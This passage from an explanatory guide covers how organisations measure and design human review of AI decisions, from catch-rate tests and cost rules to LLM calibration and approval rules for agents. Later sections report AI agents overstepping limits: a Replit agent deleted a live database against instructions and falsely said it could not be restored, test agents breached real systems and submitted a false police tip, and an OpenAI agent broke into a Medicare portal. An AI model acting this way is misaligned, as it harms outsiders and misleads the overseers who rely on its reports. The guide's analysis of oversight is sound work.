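The override rates are identical, but the second agency is wrongly stopping about 45 times as many payments. Fifty planted errors are enough to tell the two agencies apart, since the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 71% to 92% in the first and 4% to 21% in the second. The estimate of 100 wrong proposals is much less certain, because dividing by a small catch rate magnifies any error in that rate.

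The test works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the agency plants only glaring mistakes, it will overestimate the catch rate. Planting 50 errors at once may put caseworkers on their guard, so the agency should spread them over several months. It must remove each planted case before it can affect a real person. It should also check a sample of overrides, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

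Mitchell and colleagues propose that when a reviewer misses planted errors, the employer should offer a break, different work or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for performance ratings. If the agency paid bonuses for catching planted errors, caseworkers would have a reason to learn to recognize the fake files instead of reading the real ones.

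### What to do about weak review

Green thinks governments rely too much on human review. He examined 41 policies on how people should oversee government algorithms and concluded that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can do this reliably. He also argues that requiring review can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

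Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any planned human review works, before the public approves it. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. His case against human review is weaker where reviewers have good independent information, as in Allegheny County, which he acknowledges as a partial exception. He criticises only the review of individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, so his argument doesn't apply to later audits.

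Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the reviewer's job instead. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the AI's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work unaided. Employers would drop targets that reward speed, and nobody would review output they benefit from approving. Research supports several of these measures individually, and Green agrees that making people decide first can help. But nobody has shown that the whole package would raise catch rates enough, and some of the measures take a lot of staff time. If a caseworker has to decide every case before she sees the system's answer, the system saves her little time.

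Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that a firm's overall accountability matters more than the individual reviewer. Accountability gives senior managers a reason to find out whether their systems work, but it doesn't stop any particular wrong decision, so a firm still needs a way to detect errors.

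In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people have seconds to decide and little information. His argument challenges the idea that higher stakes call for more human approval. He imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van and then see one. He says commanders should decide in advance how much risk to accept of missing an attacker or killing a civilian, and build that decision into the system. In his view, operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each target.

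Santoro presents no experiments, and he assumes that the operator has no information the system lacks, which is false for a soldier who can see children getting out of the van. His argument also depends on speed, which a welfare agency can usually control. For example, the agency can keep paying someone for another week while a caseworker phones the employer.

### Whether to drop the review

When reviewers catch few errors, removing them changes little, but that doesn't show the system is accurate enough to run without them. Suppose the welfare agency's system proposes 10,000 stops a year and 200 are wrong, as in the earlier example, and caseworkers catch 10% of those. Removing the caseworkers would raise the number of wrong stops from 180 to 200. If 200 wrong stops a year are too many, then 180 are too many as well, and the agency shouldn't run the system in its current form with or without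 caseworkers.

Green makes the same point about a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. He argues that if the court wouldn't have trusted the score without a judge, it had little evidence for trusting it with one. He would have governments improve a faulty algorithm or, failing that, stop using it, rather than let it run alone.

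Dropping review makes sense when the system's errors would be tolerable without a reviewer, as may be true of the shop's refund assistant. It also makes sense when reviewers make a good system worse, as people did with the fake hotel reviews. To find out whether its reviewers help, the agency can take a few hundred cases with known answers and compare the errors made by the system alone, by caseworkers alone, and by both together. Caseworkers alone might do worst, but going back to them could still be safer if the system has faults that repeat across thousands of cases.

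Michigan's fraud findings show why an agency needs to look at the system's errors as well as the reviewers'. Even among the unappealed findings that the computer had referred to an investigator, the state later reversed 44%. The investigators hadn't prevented these wrong accusations, but removing the investigators wouldn't fix the problem.

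## Work out which cases are worth reviewing

Once an organisation has measured how often its reviewers catch errors, it can estimate whether a review prevents more harm than it costs. It needs five figures for each kind of case:

- p, the probability that the system's output is wrong
- L, the loss from an error that nobody corrects
- r, the recoverable share, which people would undo later anyway
- d, the reviewers' catch rate
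- c, the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected harm per case is p × (1 − r) × L. A reviewer who checks the case before it takes effect prevents a fraction d of that harm, so review pays when

d × p × (1 − r) × L > c

This is a fuller version of the cost-loss model, which meteorologists use to decide when a forecast justifies paying for protection against bad weather. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the simple model to AI answers. A person should check an answer if the probability of a fault is higher than the cost of the check divided by the loss the fault would cause. With a 30% chance of a fault, a check is worth making if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%. The simple model assumes that reviewers catch every fault and that nobody can undo one later.

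### Refunds and stopped payments

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 2% of refunds wrong, and each error costs $40 on average, including business lost from customers who never come back. Later corrections undo 90% of the harm, an employee catches 60% of errors, and each check costs $1.50 in employee time. Review then prevents about 5 cents of harm per case, far less than the check costs. The 90% is probably too high, since many customers won't bother to complain. But even if nobody corrected anything later and the employee caught every error, each $1.50 check would prevent only 80 cents of harm on average.

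The welfare agency's system also gets 2% wrong, but each wrongly stopped payment causes an average loss of $5,000. That average includes the missing payment, late fees and rent arrears, plus the much larger losses of the few households that are evicted. Caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, and each review costs $12.

Appeals can undo harm only for people who appeal. If a fifth of those affected appeal, and appeals undo 90% of the harm to them, the recoverable share is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, which is close to the 16% estimated earlier for this agency. Review then prevents about $49 of harm per case. Over 10,000 proposed stops a year, the agency would spend $120,000 to prevent $492,000 of harm. An official who assumes that appeals undo 90% of the harm in every case will calculate that review prevents only $6 of harm per case, so its $12 cost will look wasteful.

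| | Refund | Stopped payment if everyone appeals | Stopped payment if a fifth appeal | The same, with weak reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability (p) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss (L) | $40 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Recoverable share (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Catch rate (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm without review | $0.08 | $10 | $82 | $82 |
| Harm that review prevents | $0.05 | $6 | $49.20 | $8.20 |
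| Cost of review (c) | $1.50 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Does review pay? | No | No | Yes | No |

### When weak review doesn't pay

In the last column, caseworkers catch only 10% of errors, so a $12 review prevents about $8 of harm. As with refunds, review costs more than the harm it prevents. But without review, the expected harm is only 8 cents per case at the shop, compared with $82 per case at the agency, or $820,000 a year.

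To decide whether to use the system at all, the agency has to compare the harm with what the system saves. If each correct stop saves $50, as in the earlier example, the system saves an average of $49 per case but does $82 of harm, so it isn't worth using without review. Weak review makes the result slightly worse, because $73.80 of harm remains and the review costs $12, for a total of $85.80. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the remaining harm and the cost of review total $44.80, so the system is just worth using.

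Poor review therefore doesn't justify using the system without review. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 60% would prevent another $41 of harm per case, so the agency could afford to give caseworkers much more time and let them see payslips.

### The cost of wrong corrections

Reviewers also change outputs that were right. If they do this to a fraction f of correct outputs, and each wrong change costs M, review pays when

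d × p × (1 − r) × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Even a low f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, can matter because an accurate system gives reviewers far more correct outputs than wrong ones. At a 2% error rate, there are 49 correct outputs for every error. If a wrong change does as much harm as a missed error, reviewers cancel out the benefit of catching 60% of errors by wrongly changing about 1.2% of correct outputs.

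At the welfare agency, a wrong change costs only the $50 that a correct stop would have saved. If caseworkers wrongly reject 10% of correct stops, these errors add $4.90 to the cost of each review. Review is still much better than no review, but the total cost rises to $49.70 per case, so the system is no longer worth running.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a nearly identical rule from the error rate that remains after review. If the error rate is 2% before review and 2.5% after, review isn't worthwhile even if it is free. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state the same condition for accuracy: sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on those cases. The system's overall accuracy is the wrong comparison because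 the organisation may be sending the reviewer only the hard cases.

### Choosing cases by the system's confidence

So far, p has been an average. If the system can indicate which outputs are most likely to be wrong, the organisation can send only those to a reviewer. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed letting the AI make the decision on mammograms it is certain about and refer the rest to a radiologist.

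In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for when a system should refer a case instead of answering. Under Chow's reject rule, the system answers only if its probability of being right is above a threshold, which depends on how bad a referral is compared with an error. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, for example, the system answers when it is more than 80% sure, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains.

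Under the review rule, a decision is worth reviewing when p, the chance that it is wrong, is higher than c ÷ (d × (1 − r) × L). This works out to about 0.5% for a stopped payment and 62.5% for a refund, so the two need different confidence thresholds. A caseworker should check a decision to stop a payment unless the system is at least 99.5% likely to be right, while a shop employee should check a refund decision only if it is more than 62.5% likely to be wrong.

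The threshold can also depend on which answer the system gives. Yu and colleagues studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" is worth reviewing only when that chance is above 33%.

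When there are too few reviewers, the organisation should start with the cases where review prevents the most harm, which may not be the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the welfare agency has one case with a 4% chance of error and a $2,000 loss if it is wrong, and another with a 2% chance and a $10,000 loss, perhaps because the household is already behind on rent. Review would save about $39 in the first case and $98 in the second.

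A refinement called learning to defer also factors in how well the human would do. The system refers a case if its own expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus a penalty for asking (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). If neither the system nor the caseworker can read a smudged payslip, referring it gains nothing. But the usual methods need training cases that every reviewer has judged, and the organisation has to retrain the system when its reviewers change, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025).

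More elaborate methods don't always do better. In the river study, Chow's rule imposed a burden equivalent to 0.42 reviews a day, compared with 0.57 for a method that combined six signs of uncertainty. The six-sign method was slightly better at ranking cases by their risk of error, but it sent more cases to review.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. It works poorly when they are far off, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). This is a serious problem with language models, because users often get a confidence figure simply by asking the model for one.

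A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they guessed, to within a year, how old someone would be at death, they gave 34% confidence, although their chance of being right was about 10%.

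Some newer models have confidence closer to their accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that the two typically differed by about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. On a harder test in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10 points and the worst of the eight models by almost 60. Even a 7-point gap is far too large for the welfare agency, which needs to know whether the chance of error is above or below 0.5%.

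A newer model can also be worse at judging how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored how well their confidence matched whether their answers were right. The two best models did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than someone who guessed every answer and always gave 25% confidence, and the worst was one of Google's more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An organisation therefore has to test confidence again whenever it changes models, and it may need a new threshold. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its work to a human.

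Poorly calibrated confidence can still help to rank cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model attempted 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%). Even so, for a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there is a 71% chance that its estimate was higher for the solved one.

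Conversely, a system that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to review. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in a small model. Its stated confidence took only eight different values across more than 10,000 answers. Nearly every answer passed a confidence threshold of 50%, and 82% of those that passed were right. They also trained a simple predictor on the model's internal signals. When they applied the same threshold to its scores, 95% of the answers that passed were right, and 76% of all the correct answers passed. The predictor was much less useful on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on.

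The safest use of stated confidence is probably to sort cases into groups, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* suggests. People check a random sample from each group, and the organisation uses the error rate they find as p for that group. Cases the system marks "95%" don't need to have a 5% error rate, because the organisation relies on the rate found in the sample.

### When the system is confidently wrong

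Referring low-confidence cases for review fails if the system gives its mistakes high confidence scores. Suppose the welfare agency can review only 2,000 of its 10,000 proposed stops and chooses those with the lowest confidence scores. If those 2,000 cases contain 150 of the 200 errors, caseworkers will catch 90 of them.

But many errors may resemble the earlier case of the recipient whose extra income was back pay. The system can be right to be certain that two income figures differ, but wrong that the recipient earned too much that month. If most errors are like this, the 2,000 least confident stops might contain only 20 errors, and caseworkers would catch 12. They would catch twice as many by reviewing 2,000 stops chosen at random.

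Unfamiliar cases are a common cause of inaccurate confidence. *Beveridge* (2026) describes a decision model whose confidence was fairly accurate on most tests. On customer-support requests, which its training hadn't covered, it gave at least 80% confidence for almost every answer but was right only 88% of the time. A shop that sent answers with less than 80% confidence to an employee would have sent almost none.

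Missing evidence can have the same effect. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez (2026) asked leading models questions about a folder of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents reduced their accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points, though some results depended on how the grading software scored the answers. He reports that the models gave the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

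AI agents are often overconfident about their own work too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then judge the finished code. The models predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, but the true rates were 22% to 35%. Telling them to look for bugs made them less overconfident. Asking several models didn't protect against overconfidence, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

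Some systems try to detect unfamiliar cases and send them all to a person. When Yu and colleagues moved their software to ten other river stations, their detector flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A real organisation would need enough staff to handle a sudden rush of cases, or would have to stop the system. It should also keep reviewing a random sample of the cases the system is confident about, because that is the only way to learn that this confidence has become unreliable.

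### When it pays to wait

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether an action is a mistake because the necessary information hasn't arrived yet. If the action is irreversible, waiting may be better than reviewing it now.

Economists developed this idea for environmental decisions. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still build there later, but once it builds, it can't restore the land after learning how valuable it was. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that waiting therefore has extra value. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the act can't be undone and there is a chance to learn more.

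For example, suppose a firm's AI system proposes to permanently delete some old customer records, which would save $3,000 in storage. There is a 20% chance that an auditor will ask for the records, in which case not having them would cost the firm $10,000. The firm will find out by the end of the month whether the auditor wants them, and keeping the records until then costs $200.

- **If the firm deletes them today**, it saves $3,000 but has a 20% chance of losing $10,000. The expected gain is $1,000, so deletion looks worthwhile.
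- **If the firm waits**, there is an 80% chance that it can safely delete the records and save $2,800. Otherwise it keeps them and saves nothing. The expected gain is $2,240.

Waiting is better by $1,240, although deleting the records today would also be profitable on average. If the firm waited but learned nothing, it could expect to gain only $800 by deleting them at the end of the month. The information it expects to get by waiting is therefore worth $1,440, and the firm should count this as an extra cost of deleting the records today.

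A reviewer who looked at the proposal today would add little, because nobody knows yet what the auditor will want. Similarly, a caseworker who has only the agency's records may learn more by waiting a few days for the employer to reply than by rereading them. But waiting can do irreversible harm, as when a patient needs urgent treatment, so the decision to wait has to account for that harm.

### What the calculation leaves out

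The agency often doesn't need to know the exact loss from a wrong stop. With the other numbers unchanged, review is worthwhile if the average loss is above about $1,220. An official who is sure only that the average is between $2,000 and $20,000 can still conclude that review is worthwhile.

Extreme losses are harder to estimate. Suppose the agency values a life at $10 million. If one wrong stop in 10,000 leads to a death, that adds $1,000 to the average loss, but a rate of one in 1,000 adds $10,000. The agency makes only 200 errors a year, so it can't tell from its own records which rate is closer. In such cases, a fixed limit is safer than an average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a maximum rate for each critical type of error. The organisation minimises costs only within those limits, and if it can't meet them, it doesn't let the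 system run automatically.

The rule also treats each case separately, although errors are often connected. If a caseworker notices that the system misreads back pay, the agency can correct 50 other cases with the same fault. At $4,100 of lasting harm per case, those corrections prevent another $205,000 of harm that the rule doesn't count. But if reviewers rely on the same faulty records as the system, they could catch almost none of the errors that affect the most people.

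Another omission is who bears the harm. The agency pays for the review, while the recipient suffers most of the loss from a wrong stop. If the agency counts only its own costs, review no longer looks worthwhile. Suppose an appeal costs it $150 to process and a fifth of the people harmed appeal. Each wrong stop then costs the agency $30 on average, and a $12 review appears to save 36 cents. The fewer people appeal, the less worthwhile review appears, even though more people are left with the loss.

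An average can also hide differences between groups. If the system gets 1% of stops wrong for people with steady wages and 6% for the fifth of recipients who work irregularly, the overall rate is 2%. Review prevents about $25 of harm per case in the first group and $148 in the second, so a short-staffed agency should review irregular workers' cases first.

### The claim to be heard by a person

No value of L can represent the view that people are owed a human decision. If the system never made a mistake, p would be zero and review would have no value under the rule, but people who hold this view would still want a human to decide. For them, the entitlement limits what an organisation may do to save money.

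Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human judgement is important because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They think people who want to replace flawed human decision-makers with machines overlook these considerations.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers several justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. Human decisions can be as hard to understand as a machine's. Humans also don't always treat people with more dignity, since a welfare claimant may find it more humiliating for a hurried official to go through their failings than for software to do it. Some people may hope that an official will show mercy, but Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Regulatory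 Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his emphasis on the quality of decisions, whether people or machines make them.

The argument Huq takes most seriously is that people may know something about their own case that the system doesn't. He discusses an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. But Huq points out that this argument supports human review after the machine's decision, when the person affected can explain what it missed.

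An organisation can therefore meet much of the claim by offering a hearing, before the decision takes effect, to anyone who asks for one. If 10% of the people facing the agency's 10,000 proposed stops ask for a hearing, and each hearing costs $60, the agency spends $60,000 a year. That is half the cost of having a caseworker review every file at $12 each. At a hearing, the recipient can also bring the payslip that is missing from the file.

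Offering a hearing doesn't ensure a good one. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that EU law lets people obtain human intervention but gives no guidance on how to judge its quality. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) concludes that the EU right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and calls for the law to find other ways of giving people agency.

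For people who mainly want a person to listen to them, a prompt hearing with someone who can change the result may be worth more than a caseworker's silent approval of a file. A later hearing won't satisfy those who insist that a human make the original decision. Hearings also can't replace the reviews that the calculation supports, because people who don't realise that a decision is wrong are unlikely to ask for a hearing.

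## Set approval rules for AI agents that take many actions

An AI agent may take dozens of actions on one case, and some can do far more harm than others. Within a minute, a shop's agent might read an order, delete a duplicate customer record and email the customer. The shop needs a separate approval rule for each action. If it sets one rule for the whole agent, either an employee has to approve every request to read an order or the agent can delete records with nobody checking.

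*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that operate ordinary software. It points out that a chatbot's mistake often remains text, but the same mistake by an agent can delete a file or leak a secret. A seemingly trivial action can also be dangerous, since a single mouse click can confirm a destructive operation.

### Sort the actions by harm and reversibility

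The organisation should start by listing the agent's tools and everything each tool can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar inventory the most basic task for a company that provides agents, covering the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A tool called "customer database" may need three entries, because reading, editing and deleting carry different risks. If a tool can run any command, nobody can list everything it can do, so the organisation should replace it with narrower tools or assume it is as dangerous as the worst command it could run.

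For each action, staff then estimate how much harm a mistake would do, including a mistake repeated across many cases, and how much of that harm people would undo in practice. The answers point to one of four rules:

- The agent can take an action without asking if mistakes do little harm.
- If a mistake could do real harm but people can reliably undo or cancel it for a while, the software can delay the action or carry it out in stages.
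- A person must approve an action first if it could do serious harm that nobody can undo.
- If the agent doesn't need an action for its work, the organisation should block it.

Anthropic's apps already let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", according to the company's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. For example, a user can let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

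Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. It can make these edits because the programmer can review them in the version history. A second AI model allows or blocks most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere.

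### A customer-service agent with eight actions

Suppose the shop's assistant can now do more than answer complaints and grant refunds. Most of the actions in this table are typical of the customer-service agents that Nannini and colleagues describe.

| Action | What a mistake does | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the help pages | Wastes a few seconds | Nothing to undo | Run |
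| Open a ticket for an employee | Wastes the employee's time | Yes | Run |
| Read an order record | May reveal another customer's details | No, once someone has seen them | Run, but only for the customer in the conversation |
| Reply to the customer | Misinforms one person | Partly, with a correction | Run, and audit a random sample |
| Refund money | Costs the shop that amount | Seldom | Run up to $125, and require approval above that |
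| Change a delivery address | Sends a parcel to the wrong place | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Email the customer, then wait an hour |
| Delete a customer record | Loses the order history | Yes, while a backup exists | Hide the record for 30 days, then require approval to delete it |
| Email everyone who bought a product | Misinforms thousands of people | No | Require approval |

Nobody can unsend a mass email or a reply to a single customer, but a bad mass email misinforms thousands of customers. If the shop required approval for every irreversible action, employees would have to read every reply.

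The $125 limit comes from the earlier rule for when review is worth its cost. With a 2% error rate, a 60% catch rate and a cost of $1.50 per check, reviewing a refund is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $125, assuming the shop never gets the money back.

Small refunds can still add up if a fault repeats. The assistant settles about 1,100 complaints a day, and perhaps half of them, or 550, end in a refund. If the payment software suspends refunds once they reach twice that number in a day, the shop can lose at most $137,500 a day (1,100 refunds of $125) without anyone approving a refund. A limit on the total value would reduce this further.

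Sorting the actions also gives employees more time for each decision. At six actions per complaint, the assistant takes 2.4 million actions a year. Approving all of them at ten seconds each would take about 6,700 hours. If the rules send only 0.5% of actions to employees, spending three minutes on each would take 600 hours.

### Enforce the rules outside the agent

The simplest way to apply these rules is to write them into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow them. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no changes. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief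 executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

Lemkin's data was recoverable, but he would have lost it if he had believed the agent. Staff should therefore test for themselves which actions they can undo.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose enforcing permissions and human checkpoints in software that sits between the agent and its tools, so that the limits don't depend on the agent restraining itself. They have prototyped parts of this design. In the shop, the payment system itself would reject any refund above $125 that no employee had approved.

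The wording of an approval request matters too. Several mistakes in Anthropic's internal log of agent errors began with a vague instruction. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A request to "clean up duplicate records" would hide this kind of mistake from the shop's employee. She could judge the request better if it named the customer, showed both records and gave the number of orders in each.

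### When a test reaches the real world

Organisations often relax their rules during testing because tests are not supposed to affect anything real. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which their agents affected real systems during testing or internal work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

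Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, so Anthropic didn't discover the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

A test can also have internet access by design. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

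In a routine test on 18 July, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

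Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had identified, some involving government websites, had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

OpenAI took about as long to report an incident in Australia. On 19 June, one of its internal agents, which had the task of researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline:

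| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach. OpenAI took more than half of the 83 days to document the incident and another 29 days to tell the agency. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days later.

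Many of the safeguards in the shop's table don't work when detection takes this long. An hour's wait before changing an address is useless if nobody looks for 81 days. An organisation should therefore keep its approval rules in force during a test until someone has checked, without relying on the agent's instructions, that the test system can't reach anything real. It should also review the agent's actions during the test and decide in advance whom to contact if the agent affects an outsider.

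### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest public study of how people oversee agents in real use. The researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from businesses and developers that build on Claude. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

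These figures suggest that most agents do fairly safe work, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. At the same rate, the shop's assistant would take 19,200 irreversible actions a year. If 1% of those were mistakes, there would be 192 mistakes a year that nobody could undo.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, the calls it had labeled as having no human involved were nearly always labeled correctly, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. The percentages are also shares of calls, not agents, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single payment. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering.

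A more serious limitation is that the researchers had to judge each call separately. Suppose an agent exports a customer list to a file, moves the file to a shared folder and then makes the folder public. Someone can reverse every step, but strangers may already have copied the list. The shop's table has the same weakness because its grades also apply to single actions. The shop could add a rule about the result, such as requiring an employee to approve anything that makes customer data available outside the company, however many steps it takes.

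Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

#### How oversight changes with experience

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic, which can follow whole sessions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, that rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

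Anthropic interprets this as a shift from prior approval to live monitoring. It argues that requiring human approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but its argument is reasonable for edits that a programmer can reverse. It is much weaker for an action like sending a mass email, which people can't undo by interrupting the agent afterward.

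The study doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of the time they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had to average about five a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

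In the wider sample, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't always dangerous, but an organisation should base its level of oversight on the harm each action could do rather than on the workload of approving it.

### Approval fatigue

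When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue makes automation bias worse, because people can end each interruption with one click. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests.

Published measurements of approval rates are scarce, and this one covers a single company's programming tool. The approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether people read what they accept. An organisation can check this by planting a few harmful requests, as in the earlier test of caseworkers, provided the software can't carry them out.

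The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often, which is one purpose of sorting the actions. Another remedy is to ask for approval of the whole task. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent presents its intended steps, and the user can edit and approve them before any work begins. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want it most. But users can't approve a step that isn't in the plan yet. If the shop's assistant discovers halfway through a task that it needs to delete a record, the employee's approval of the plan shouldn't cover the deletion.

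#### Letting another model approve

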